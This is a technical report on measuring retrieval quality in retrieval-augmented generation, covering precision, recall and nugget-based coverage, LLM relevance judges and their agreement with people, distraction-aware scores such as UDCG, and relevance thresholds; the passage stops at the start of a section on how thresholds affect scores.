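# Measuring retrieval quality in retrieval-augmented generation: relevance and coverage

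## What relevance and coverage each measure

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from texts found by a search component, the retriever. The operator first splits a collection of documents into passages, which software documentation often calls chunks, and builds a searchable index of them. When a question comes in, the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it and keeps the best few. These go into the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The passages that the model receives for one question are called the retrieved context. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines that analyse the results of a first search for gaps and then search again.

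Retrieval can fail in two ways. First, the passages may not help answer the question. Such passages also do harm, because the model conditions its output on everything in the prompt. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) describes how noise among the passages can lead to fabrications or spurious justifications. Second, the passages may all be useful but leave out part of what the question needs, so the model has to omit the missing part, supply it from memory or guess.

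Missing facts can harm answers much more than irrelevant ones. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested this with knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked triples. Removing the chain of facts that leads to the answer cut the answer score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.231 under a permissive prompt and to 0.005 under a strict one. Keeping the chain and filling the rest of the context with unrelated facts did not measurably lower the score. However, the chain made up on average 23 of the 50 triples, so even the noisiest contexts were only about half unrelated facts.

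Relevance is how useful a single passage is for answering the question. An assessor, either a person or a language model with a grading prompt, judges it passage by passage. Many evaluators grade relevance on a scale, but the rest of this report treats it as yes or no. Coverage is the share of the information needed to answer the question that the retrieved passages contain as a set.

### Precision, recall and coverage at a cutoff

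Evaluators usually score only the top of the ranking, down to a cutoff k, since those are the passages that reach the model. For any question, the passages in a collection fall into four groups, which Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, sets out in a table: relevant and retrieved (a), retrieved but not relevant (b), relevant but missed (c), and neither (d). Precision is a/(a + b) and recall is a/(a + c). With a cutoff, they become:

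Precision@k = (relevant passages among the top k) ÷ k

Recall@k = (relevant passages among the top k) ÷ (relevant passages in the whole collection)

If a retriever returns three passages, two of them relevant, and the collection holds four relevant passages, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4.

Coverage is calculated like recall but counts facts. The usual unit is the nugget, one atomic fact that a complete answer should contain. Some evaluators split the question into sub-questions and count those instead.

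Coverage@k = (nuggets found in at least one of the top k passages) ÷ (nuggets the question needs)

The change of unit matters because passages overlap. If ten passages repeat one fact, all ten add to recall, but only the first one retrieved adds to coverage. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test sets for coverage, therefore treats high recall as sufficient but not necessary for coverage. Strictly, only complete recall is sufficient, because a retriever that finds nineteen of twenty relevant passages may have missed the only one that states a particular fact. Repetition is also less useful in RAG than in ordinary search, where a person reading a list of results may welcome a second source. When a model merges its sources into one text, a passage that repeats an earlier one adds little.

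Coverage can fall even when the relevance score barely changes. *CoverageBench* reports an example from NeuCLIR, a task in which systems write reports from news articles. Samuel and colleagues took the results of a strong retriever and reordered them with a second model, a reranker. The relevance score over the top twenty documents (nDCG, which rewards relevant documents near the top) went from 0.819 to 0.821, while the share of subtopics covered by the top twenty fell from 0.836 to 0.786. That is a loss of about three quarters of a subtopic per topic, though the size of the drop is uncertain because NeuCLIR has only 19 topics. On the suite's TREC 2024 RAG collection, the same reranker raised both scores. Relevance and coverage often move together, but an evaluator who measures only relevance will miss the cases where they don't.

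### A worked example

Suppose an employee asks how the company's parental leave policy works. A complete answer needs five facts: the length of the leave (F1), the pay during it (F2), who qualifies (F3), how much notice to give (F4) and whether parents may split the leave (F5). Two retrievers each return five passages. The table lists which of these facts each passage contains.

| Rank | Retriever A | Retriever B |
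|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1, F2 | F1, F2 |
| 2 | F1 | nothing useful |
| 3 | F2 | F3 |
| 4 | F1, F2 | nothing useful |
| 5 | F1 | F4 |

Every passage from A helps to answer the question, so A's precision is 5/5. The passages contain only two of the five facts, F1 and F2, so its coverage is 2/5. B returns three relevant passages, so its precision is only 3/5, but they contain four of the facts, so its coverage is 4/5. A's passages support an answer about the length and pay of the leave, but not about who qualifies for it.

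Recall over passages gives the opposite result. Suppose the collection holds only eight relevant passages: the five that A found and one each for F3, F4 and F5. B's first passage is the same as A's. A's recall is then 5/8 and B's is 3/8, although B's context supports twice as many of the needed facts. A scores higher because of the four passages after its first, which only repeat the length and pay of the leave.

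A single score can hide large differences between retrievers, as when the plain average of precision and coverage is 0.70 for both A and B. The usual way to combine precision and recall is the F-measure, a weighted harmonic mean that Sanderson gives as 1/(α/P + (1 − α)/R), where P is precision, R is recall and α is the weight on precision. With coverage in place of recall and equal weights, A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.69. With α at 0.8 the order reverses, to 0.77 for A and 0.63 for B, so the ranking depends on the chosen weight. Even with an agreed weight, the score does not show what to repair. At equal weights, a third retriever with a precision of 4/5 and a coverage of 3/5 scores the same as B.

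### Reasons for keeping the scores apart

The most practical reason is that low precision and low coverage call for different repairs. For a context like A's, where the passages are on topic but together miss something, Splunk's *Context relevance* recommends retrieving more passages, trying another retriever or adding data sources. For a context like B's, which has the right information among a lot of noise, it recommends filtering, reranking or retrieving fewer passages. Applied to the wrong retriever, the advice is useless or harmful. Cutting A down to its first passage would save space but leave coverage at 2/5, while doing the same to B would raise precision to 1 but lose F3 and F4. If no document in the collection covers whether parents may split the leave, no change to the search will produce F5, and somebody has to add a document that does.

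The causes of poor recall and poor relevancy also differ, though they overlap more than some guidance suggests. The documentation for Chroma, a database for this kind of search, links recall to the embedding model (which turns texts into vectors for comparison) and the distance function, and relevancy to the number of results and chunk size. But the number of results also affects recall.

That number is the cutoff k, and raising it tends to increase recall and coverage but lower precision. Recall and coverage can't fall, because the passages already in the list stay there. Precision usually falls because the retriever ranks its best candidates first, so each further passage is less likely to be relevant. *SpectRAG* (2026), a study of how to choose passages for a limited context, describes this trade-off between precision and recall, and *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*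 (2025) adds that the extra passages dilute the relevant ones. As k goes from 1 to 5, retriever B's coverage is 2/5, 2/5, 3/5, 3/5, 4/5, while its precision is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, which is an overall decline but not a steady one. The trade-off doesn't occur for retriever A, whose precision stays at 1 and coverage at 2/5 for every value of k, because each new passage is relevant but repeats information already covered.

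*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) measured the gain from increasing k, the number of passages retrieved per question, on 500 questions that each had one known source paragraph. The retriever found the source for 72.6% of the questions with two passages, 77.8% with three, 80.7% with four and 83.4% with five. The fifth passage therefore supplied the source for fewer than 3% of the questions, and for the rest it added text without finding a missing source. Whether the fifth passage is worth including depends on how well the generating model handles the extra text, which neither relevance nor coverage measures.

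Recall also requires an evaluator to know more than precision does. Precision uses only groups a and b in Sanderson's table, which are both in the retrieved list. Recall needs c, the relevant passages that the retriever missed. Databricks' *Assess performance*, written for users of its software, states that computing precision "does not require knowing all relevant items", while recall needs a ground truth that contains all of them. Someone who reads B's five passages can work out its precision, but can't tell from them that the collection also contains a sixth passage, on splitting the leave.

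Measuring coverage takes less information than measuring recall over passages, because it requires a list of the relevant facts rather than of every relevant passage. A person or a program still has to write that list. If an evaluator doesn't think to include splitting the leave, B will get full coverage, 4/4. A high coverage score is therefore only as reliable as the list, whereas an evaluator can verify a low precision score by reading the retrieved passages.

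### Where the measures come from

Precision and recall go back to tests of library catalogues in the 1950s. By Sanderson's account, Gull appears to have been the first to describe recall, in a comparison of two catalogues using 15,000 entries and 98 requests. He calculated it by dividing "actual retrieval" by "optimum retrieval". The two groups behind the catalogues judged relevance separately and disagreed widely, which remains a problem in the field. Kent and colleagues then described precision and recall together, calling them the "pertinence factor" and the "recall factor", and argued that neither was sufficient alone.

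The experimental tradition proper began with Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, whose projects ran from 1958 to 1966. In the first project, each question came from a known document, and a search succeeded if it found that document. One objection, recounted in Robertson's *On the history of evaluation in IR* (2008), was that this measured recall and ignored precision. For the second project, Cleverdon had judges mark which documents were relevant to each question. The documents, questions, and judgments together formed a test collection in the modern sense. He also described the inverse relationship between recall and precision: if a searcher broadens a query to find more relevant documents, a larger share of the results will almost inevitably be irrelevant. The most direct continuation of his method is TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a series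 of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Judges in this tradition assessed each document separately. Goffman objected early on that a document may no longer be relevant to a reader who has already seen its contents elsewhere, but researchers did not seriously address this until decades later, when they developed measures that penalise repetition.

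Scoring by facts came from the evaluation of answers. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) reports a NIST pilot with 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". For each question, an assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that could be judged present or absent in a response, and marked some of them as vital. A nugget that a system repeated counted once. For the question about Christopher Reeve, the vital nuggets were his acting career, his accident and his treatment. A sample response contained two of these, so its recall was 2/3. When a second assessor repeated the work, the ranking of the eight competing systems changed only for one pair with nearly equal scores. This is encouraging for a method that relies on personal judgement, although the pilot was small.

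Voorhees also found precision over facts unworkable, a problem that bears on the choice of units today. Recall alone could not serve as the final score, because a system could score perfectly by returning the entire document collection. But precision requires a count of all the facts in a response, and in a trial before the pilot, assessors found listing them too difficult to be practical. The pilot used response length as a crude substitute.

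Passages don't have this problem because they are already separate units that can be counted. This is a good reason to measure precision in passages and coverage in facts, even though the two scores then have different units.

NIST adopted the method for the question answering track of TREC 2003, where definition questions were one of three separately scored types, according to NIST's *Proceedings*. Researchers on automatic summarisation developed a similar technique, which weights each fact by the number of people who thought it worth including. The recent TREC tracks on RAG draw on both methods, and *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) ranks the participating systems by the nuggets in their answers. *CoverageBench* applies lists of nuggets to the retrieved documents instead of the answers, which gives coverage as defined above.

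### What the tools call them

Software for evaluating RAG systems implements both ideas, but the names conflict, most of all "context relevance". In TruLens' *The RAG Triad*, it means that each chunk is relevant to the question. Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* and AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance* also use it for relevance. Splunk and Galileo's *Context relevance* use it for coverage, meaning whether the context as a whole contains enough to answer the question fully. Fiddler's *ContextRelevance* also describes a check for sufficient context, with three possible scores. Retriever A would score very high on the TruLens measure and low on Splunk's.

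"Fidelity" is another misleading term, because it suggests faithfulness to a source. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* defines it as the number of good documents returned out of all known good documents, which is recall over documents. It would favour A in the example.

Ragas uses "context recall" for two different measures. The main one, *Context Recall*, is the share of claims in a reference answer (an answer that someone has approved in advance as correct and complete) that the retrieved context supports. DeepEval's *Contextual Recall* works the same way. The other Ragas measure compares the identifiers of retrieved passages with a list of the passages the search should have found. With complete references, A would score 0.40 on the claims and 0.63 on the identifiers.

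"Context precision" usually depends on the order of the passages as well as their relevance. B's plain precision is 0.60. Ragas' *Context Precision* averages the precision at each rank that holds a relevant passage, which gives 0.76. Splunk weights each passage by one divided by its rank, which gives 0.67. DeepEval's *Contextual Relevancy* does not depend on rank and counts statements instead of passages, so a long passage with one useful sentence lowers the score.

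Some tools replace the share of facts with a verdict on whether the context is sufficient. Databricks has one such measure, and Microsoft's *RetrievalSufficiency judge* describes another. A strict verdict would fail both A and B, so it would not distinguish two facts from four.

| Name in the tool | Tool | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | AWS, Ragas, TruLens | Relevance |
| Context relevance | Fiddler, Galileo, Splunk | Coverage |
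| Chunk relevance | Databricks, Splunk | Relevance |
| Contextual relevancy | DeepEval | Relevance, by statement |
| Context precision | Ragas, Splunk | Relevance, weighted by rank |
| Context coverage | AWS | Coverage |
| Context recall, contextual recall | Ragas, DeepEval | Coverage |
| Context sufficiency, retrieval sufficiency | Databricks, Microsoft | Coverage, as a verdict |
| Document recall | Databricks | Recall over documents |
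| Fidelity | Microsoft | Recall over documents |

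## Scoring the relevance of each passage

To score relevance, the evaluator writes an instruction that defines the grades, a judge uses it to grade each retrieved passage, and a formula combines the grades for each question into one number. The judge may be a person, but evaluators of RAG systems often use a language model with a grading prompt (an LLM judge), because even a small test of 200 questions with five passages each requires 1,000 judgements.

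### Writing the grading instruction

Many evaluators use the four-point relevance scale from TREC's Deep Learning track, a shared test of passage search. The definitions below follow *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2025), and the examples apply them to the question about parental leave.

| Grade | Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | Deals with the question and contains the exact answer | A policy page that states the length of the leave and the pay |
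| 2 | Highly relevant | Has some answer, but an unclear one or one buried in other material | A long page on staff benefits with a line on who qualifies |
| 1 | Related | Seems to be on the subject but does not answer the question | An announcement that the company has revised its leave policy |
| 0 | Irrelevant | Has nothing to do with the question | The rules for the car park |

The hardest grades to tell apart are "related" and "has some answer", because passages in both share the question's subject and much of its vocabulary. The prompt in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) separates them with a test in which the judge imagines writing an answer to the question. A passage gets a 2 if any of its information would go into that answer, and a 1 if it seems related but has nothing to use. A passage that is mainly about the question, or contains vital information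 on it, gets a 3. The announcement about the revised policy fails the test even if it mentions parental leave in every sentence, because it supplies no fact for the answer.

The scale works best for questions with a single answer. If a question needs five facts, there may be no single passage that contains "the exact answer", and a passage that clearly states only one of them, such as the notice period, could reasonably get a 2 or a 3. Evaluators with questions of this kind should specify in the instruction how to score such passages, preferably with examples. The calculations below count a passage as relevant if it contains at least one of the five facts. The next section discusses where to set the relevance cutoff in general.

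A yes-or-no instruction avoids some of these difficulties. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a list of acceptable answers and told it to accept a passage only if it directly supports one of them. Their prompt also shows near misses, such as a text that discusses the casting of a film role without naming the actor.

### Judging the passages

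The judge usually takes one question and one passage at a time and returns a grade. Much of the research below uses UMBRELA, an open-source tool that reproduces the grading prompt of Microsoft's Bing search engine.

Farzi and Dietz break the relevance judgement into four criteria: how precisely the passage answers the question, whether it has the same subject as the whole question, how much of it deals with that subject, and whether it gives useful background. A language model grades each criterion from 0 to 3 in a separate prompt, and a final prompt combines the four grades into an overall grade. In a simpler version, a program replaces the final prompt and adds up the four grades. A total of 10 to 12 becomes an overall grade of 3, 7 to 9 becomes 2, 5 or 6 becomes 1, and anything lower becomes 0. A person can check the separate grades to see why a passage received its overall grade.

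Another option is to show the judge two passages and ask which is better. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, tested this with GPT-4o on four collections that people had graded. When one passage had the top human grade for its question and the other was irrelevant, GPT-4o picked the right one 91% of the time in direct comparisons, while UMBRELA's grades put the two in the right order 79% of the time. For ranking whole search systems, however, UMBRELA and a plain yes-or-no prompt both came closer to the human result on average than the comparisons did. Comparisons also give no count of relevant passages, so an evaluator can't calculate precision from them.

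### Agreement between LLM judges and people

Researchers measure agreement between two sets of relevance labels at two levels. Cohen's kappa compares individual labels and corrects for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kendall's tau compares the rankings of search systems that result from each set of labels. A tau of 0.9 means that the rankings order 5% of system pairs differently.

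LLM judges are much better at ranking search systems than at grading individual passages. Rahmani and colleagues collected 42 sets of LLM labels for 4,423 question-passage pairs that human assessors had graded. Agreement with the human grades on the four-point scale was low, with kappa between 0.06 and 0.29. Merging the grades into relevant and not relevant raised the best kappa to about 0.43. When the same labels were used to rank search systems, the rankings correlated closely with those from human labels, with tau between 0.83 and 0.95.

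For comparison, Arabzadeh and Clarke cite an older TREC collection that two sets of people judged independently. Their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.52, and the resulting system rankings agreed with a tau of about 0.90. By that standard, an LLM judge is less reliable than a second person on a single passage and about as good at ranking systems, though the comparison is rough because the data sets differ. Rankings can stay accurate despite many wrong labels because each system's score averages over many passages and questions, and errors that affect all systems alike don't change their order.

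An evaluator can trust a comparison of two retrievers over a whole test set more than the score for one question. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites evidence that agreement on system rankings weakens when the comparison covers a single topic. It also describes work on Brazilian Portuguese collections in which LLM labels preserved the ranking of systems by nDCG, which gives more weight to the top ranks, but not by precision over the top ten results. Most of the reassuring results concern nDCG and may not carry over to precision.

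The absolute level of the scores is even less certain, because some judges give higher grades than others. In the data of Rahmani and colleagues, people gave 27% of the passages a grade of 2 or 3. One GPT-4o judge with the UMBRELA prompt gave those grades to 19%, and a small Llama model that graded by four criteria gave them to 60%. The Llama judge still had one of the highest taus, 0.95. Its labels would be good enough for choosing between two retrievers, but a precision calculated from them would be far too high.

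Small models tend to grade passages too generously. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two TREC collections. The models graded 45% to 67% of the passages above the human grade and 5% to 12% below it. They seldom gave an irrelevant passage the top grade and more often raised it to a 1 or a 2, where a threshold for relevance is likely to fall. Their confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong labels, so it did not help identify the errors. The grades also fell when the researchers shortened passages without changing their meaning.

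Larger models with more information may do better. Trappolini and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Llama 3.3 70B on 1,500 passages, using their yes-or-no prompt, which included the acceptable answers, and found that the two models agreed with a kappa of 0.85. But two models can make the same mistakes, so this does not show that either agrees with people.

Human grades for a sample of the evaluator's own passages are a better check. They show whether the judge's grades are too high or too low, and by how much. Evaluators can also use human grades to train a classifier instead of prompting a model. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) cites small classifiers, trained on 64 to 256 human judgements per topic, that agree with people more than prompted models do. Few RAG evaluators could collect that many judgements for every question.

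### Soboroff's objection

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects on principle to using LLM judges in TREC-style evaluations. He argues that searching and judging are the same task, since a retriever and a judge both predict which passages are relevant. An evaluation treats the judge's predictions as the truth and scores the retriever against them, so no retriever can score higher than one that reproduces the judge's labels exactly. If a retriever finds a useful passage that the judge wrongly graded 0, its score goes down.

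An evaluation that uses a model's labels therefore can't show that a system is better than that model. Soboroff expects this problem to grow with time, because a newer and better model will look worse than the old one when it disagrees with the old model's wrong labels. He also asks why anyone who trusts a model to judge relevance would not use it as the search system.

Human labels impose the same kind of ceiling, as Soboroff acknowledges, and human assessors make mistakes too. He argues that human performance is still the right ideal to measure against, because search systems exist to extend what people can do.

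Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), including Soboroff, reached the opposite conclusion in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, using results from the TREC 2024 RAG track. They found that UMBRELA's labels could replace human ones for measuring a system's overall performance. Adding human help to the LLM's work did not bring the rankings any closer to the fully human result. This is good evidence that the ceiling did little damage across the 2024 systems as a group, but it does not refute the argument of principle, which concerns systems about as good as the judge.

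*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) examined the best systems in the same data. Tau was 0.89 over all 75 systems but only 0.51 among the top 20, where the two sets of labels ordered about a quarter of the system pairs differently. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because people had judged only 27 of the questions. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) also found that LLM labels rank the top systems unfairly, and that they produce many statistically significant differences that human labels do not confirm.

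Scoring is harder when the system being scored contains the judge. One team deliberately had GPT-4o order a run by its own relevance judgements and submitted it to the track. The run came fifth under the automatic labels and 28th under the human ones. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. The human scores rose, so UMBRELA is a good ranker, but it stopped working as a measure. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 on human ones. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many authors warn of this circularity but few have studied it empirically.

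Soboroff himself accepts labels from a model that has more information about relevance than the systems under test, for example one trained on human judgements for the same topics. A judge given a reference answer arguably has such an advantage, since the retriever has to search without one. The objection is therefore weak when a strong model with a reference answer scores a simple embedding search, but much stronger when the same model reranks the passages and then grades them.

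Others would divide the work between LLMs and human assessors. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, propose guardrails for using LLM labels and tests for their harmful effects. Soboroff himself suggests that a model could check human assessors' work for mistakes, and that LLM labels may be good enough as noisy training data.

### Combining the grades

Plain precision was 5/5 for retriever A and 3/5 for retriever B. The order-sensitive version in Ragas has this formula:

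Context precision@K = Σ (precision@k × v_k) ÷ (relevant passages among the top K)

The sum runs over the ranks k from 1 to K, and v_k is 1 if the passage at rank k is relevant and 0 otherwise. All of A's passages are relevant, so every term is 1 and the score is 5/5, or 1.0. B has relevant passages at ranks 1, 3 and 5, so its score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3, which is the 0.76 given earlier. Swapping B's first two passages would lower the score to 0.59, even though the model would receive the same texts.

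The formula does not penalize irrelevant passages ranked below the last relevant one. Suppose a third retriever returns one relevant passage followed by four irrelevant ones. Only rank 1 contributes to the sum, and precision there is 1, so dividing by the one relevant passage gives a score of 1.0. This retriever ties with A and beats B, although its plain precision is only 0.2. In an example from the Ragas documentation, a question about the Eiffel Tower retrieves a relevant passage and one about the Brandenburg Gate. The score is 1.0 when the Brandenburg Gate passage is ranked second and 0.5 when it is ranked first.

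Irrelevant passages lower context precision only when a relevant passage comes after them. The metric is therefore a reasonable test of whether a reranker puts relevant passages first, but a poor measure of how many irrelevant passages reach the model. Evaluators can measure that by reporting plain precision as well.

The most common score for graded labels is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. It divides each passage's grade by a number that grows with its rank, adds up the results, and compares the total with that of an ideal order:

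DCG@k = Σ grade_i ÷ log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ (DCG@k of the ideal order)

Suppose B's five passages have the grades 3, 1, 2, 0 and 2. Its DCG is 3 + 0.63 + 1 + 0 + 0.77 = 5.40. The best order of the same passages, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, gives 5.69, so nDCG is 0.95. Trappolini and colleagues also define the ideal order from the retrieved list itself, so one relevant passage followed by four useless ones again scores 1.0. An evaluator who has labels for the whole collection can avoid this fault by using the best possible list from the collection instead.

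nDCG gives less weight to lower-ranked passages, on the assumption that a person reads down the list and may stop at any point. A language model, however, receives all the passages at once. Trappolini and colleagues moved one relevant passage through a context of irrelevant ones and found that the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was highest when the passage was near either end and lower when it was in the middle. nDCG, however, fell steadily as the passage moved from the first rank to the last.

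### Usefulness to the model

A person can skim past an irrelevant passage, but the same passage may lead a model to a wrong answer. Some irrelevant passages are more likely to do this than others. Car park rules are unlikely to affect an answer about parental leave, whereas a foreign subsidiary's leave policy could easily end up in it. Precision does not reflect this difference, because both passages count as irrelevant.

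Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure this difference. They give the model a question with a single irrelevant passage and tell it to answer from the passage, or to output NO-RESPONSE if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does not abstain:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Here q is the question and p is the passage. A value near 0 means that the model treats the passage as useless, and a value near 1 means that it will almost certainly try to answer. The calculation takes little compute because the model only processes the prompt and doesn't generate an answer. However, a model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory, which would raise the value for a harmless passage. The measure is therefore used to rank passages for the same question, since this error should affect all of them about equally.

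They also found that better retrieval can make the remaining errors more harmful. Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down, and adding a reranker made those in the top positions more distracting on average. An irrelevant passage that a good reranker ranks highly resembles an answer closely enough to mislead the generating model too.

Trappolini and colleagues tested how this affects answers. They gave six models questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, each with one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. The irrelevant passages were either all weak distractors (an effect below 0.2) or all strong ones (above 0.8).

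| Model | Accuracy with weak distractors (%) | Accuracy with strong distractors (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 81.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama 8B | 89.4 | 82.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama 70B | 90.3 | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 84.0 | 78.9 | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3 | 82.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 87.8 | 78.7 | 9.1 |

Every model lost between 5 and 9 points when given strong distractors. Precision is 1/5 in both conditions, and none of the ordinary scores differs between them. The largest model lost about as much as the smaller ones, so size alone gave no protection within this range. Noise matters most when it resembles an answer, which also fits the knowledge-graph experiment in the previous section, where unrelated facts did no measurable harm.

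### UDCG

The same team built a score on this idea, called UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain). It starts from the utility u of each passage. For a relevant passage, u is the probability that the model answers when it sees only that passage. For an irrelevant one, u is the distracting effect with a minus sign. The score for k passages is:

UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) Σ u⁻ )

The first sum adds the positive utilities and the second adds the negative ones. The weight γ, set to 1/3, reduces the influence of distraction. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ at 1/3, the score can only lie between about 0.42 and 0.73, so small differences matter and a value of 0.7 is very good.

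Suppose a context has one relevant passage with a utility of 0.9 and four irrelevant ones. If each irrelevant passage has a distracting effect of 0.1, the sum inside σ is 0.18 − 0.027 and UDCG is 0.54. If each has an effect of 0.9, the sum is 0.18 − 0.24 and UDCG is 0.49. UDCG therefore distinguishes the two contexts, which precision could not. However, it measures only relevance and does not account for repetition. In the parental leave example, four of A's passages repeat the first, but if every relevant passage had a utility of 0.9, A would still score 0.71 and B at most 0.63.

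Trappolini and colleagues used six models and five sets of questions to test how well the score predicts answers. Three sets covered general knowledge from Wikipedia, one was biomedical, and one came from a test of when models should abstain. For each question, they drew ten contexts of five passages each from the top 25 results. Only half of the contexts contained a relevant passage. They ranked the ten contexts by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers, and correlated this ranking with each score's ranking.

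Averaged over the thirty combinations of model and question set, the correlation was 0.54 for nDCG, 0.58 for plain precision and 0.64 for UDCG. The largest reported gain of UDCG over nDCG is 36%, but the gain between these averages is about 18%. UDCG beat precision, and precision beat nDCG, in all thirty combinations. An evaluator who cannot calculate UDCG would therefore lose less accuracy by using plain precision than by using nDCG, the most established score in the field.

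The design somewhat favours scores that depend on relevance labels, because an answer counted as correct only if the context contained a relevant passage. A right answer from the model's memory did not count. This makes sense for a test of retrieval, but the correlations would probably be lower in a system that lets the model use what it already knows.

The researchers removed parts of the score to see which ones produced the gain. On Natural Questions, precision had an average correlation of 0.55. Replacing the yes-or-no labels of relevant passages with their utilities raised it to 0.58, and subtracting distraction raised it to 0.61. Measuring how well the model can use relevant passages therefore helped at least as much as measuring how badly irrelevant ones mislead it. Learning a separate weight for each position barely improved on the simple formula, which suggests that the order of five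 passages has little effect on the answer in realistic contexts.

The utilities can also be used to choose passages. The researchers picked the best five of 25 passages for each question, once by relevance labels alone and once by utility. Choosing by utility raised Llama 70B's correct answers only from 78.4% to 80.2%, but cut its wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%. Most of the benefit came from the model abstaining instead of answering wrongly, which is valuable where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

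UDCG has two main limits. First, the tests used questions with short, checkable answers and did not examine questions that require several passages together. A passage that gives only the notice period might make the model answer with full confidence, and its utility would be high even though four facts were missing. Second, the calculation needs the model's output probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. The test data were also all in English. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the much stronger models of late 2026 is unknown.

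### eRAG

eRAG, an earlier method that Salemi and Zamani published in 2024, grades each passage by the quality of the answer the model gives when it receives the question and only that passage. The evaluator then uses these grades to compute a standard score such as nDCG. Trappolini and colleagues report that the original study found this improved the correlation with the quality of the final answers.

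It did badly in their own comparison. Its correlation with the outcomes averaged 0.18 and was close to zero or negative on two of the five question sets. When they used it to choose the best five of 25 passages, only 71% to 77% of the contexts contained a relevant passage, although one was available for 87% of the questions.

They give two reasons. First, eRAG has no negative grades, so a passage that misleads the model scores no worse than one that has no effect. Second, they measured answer quality with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the answer and the reference share in the same order, so a correct answer in different words can score low and a wrong one in similar words can score high. A better check of the answers could fix the second problem, so the comparison counts against this version of eRAG more than against the idea behind it.

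Every method that tests passages one at a time, including UDCG, can also miss how passages affect the answer in combination. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows cases in which each passage alone led the model to the correct answer, but all of them together led to a wrong one. Conversely, when a question needs several facts, a necessary passage can score low on its own. B's third passage states only who qualifies for parental leave, so an answer from it alone would miss four of the five facts and get a low grade from eRAG, even though no other passage in B's context states who qualifies.

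## Choosing the grade at which a passage counts as relevant

Precision, recall and context precision require a yes-or-no relevance judgment for each passage, but a judge using the four-point scale gives each passage a grade from 0 to 3. The evaluator converts these grades by choosing a relevance threshold, the lowest grade at which a passage counts as relevant. With a threshold of 2, only passages graded 2 or 3 count as relevant. The choice of threshold can change a precision score severalfold for the same passages.

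### Three kinds of threshold

Software documentation also uses "threshold" for two other settings. One is a pass mark for a finished score. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* describes a tool in which a language model rates the whole retrieved context from 1 to 5, and the software prints "pass" if the rating reaches a set number, 3 in the example. A companion tool uses labelled documents, and its example has pass marks of 0.5 for both nDCG and fidelity. Raising a pass mark turns some passes into fails but does not change the score. A comment in the sample code calls these pass marks "binarization" thresholds, which is confusing because search researchers use that term for turning grades into yes-or-no labels.

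The other setting is a similarity limit inside the retriever. Some systems discard passages whose vectors fall below a minimum similarity to the question's vector. This limit changes what the model receives and so can change the answers, whereas a relevance threshold changes only which passages the evaluator counts as relevant.

A passage can have a high similarity score and still be judged irrelevant. In *Lightweight Relevance Grader in RAG*, Jeong (2025) ran 160 business questions against a database of news articles every day for 90 days and kept the five most similar articles each time. A large Llama model, whose labels were treated as the truth, then labeled about 45,000 pairs of question and article and marked only 12.3% as relevant. The similarity scores had two peaks, with the relevant articles around the higher one, so a minimum similarity score would have removed some of the irrelevant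 articles.

From here on, "threshold" means the relevance threshold.

### Effect on the scores

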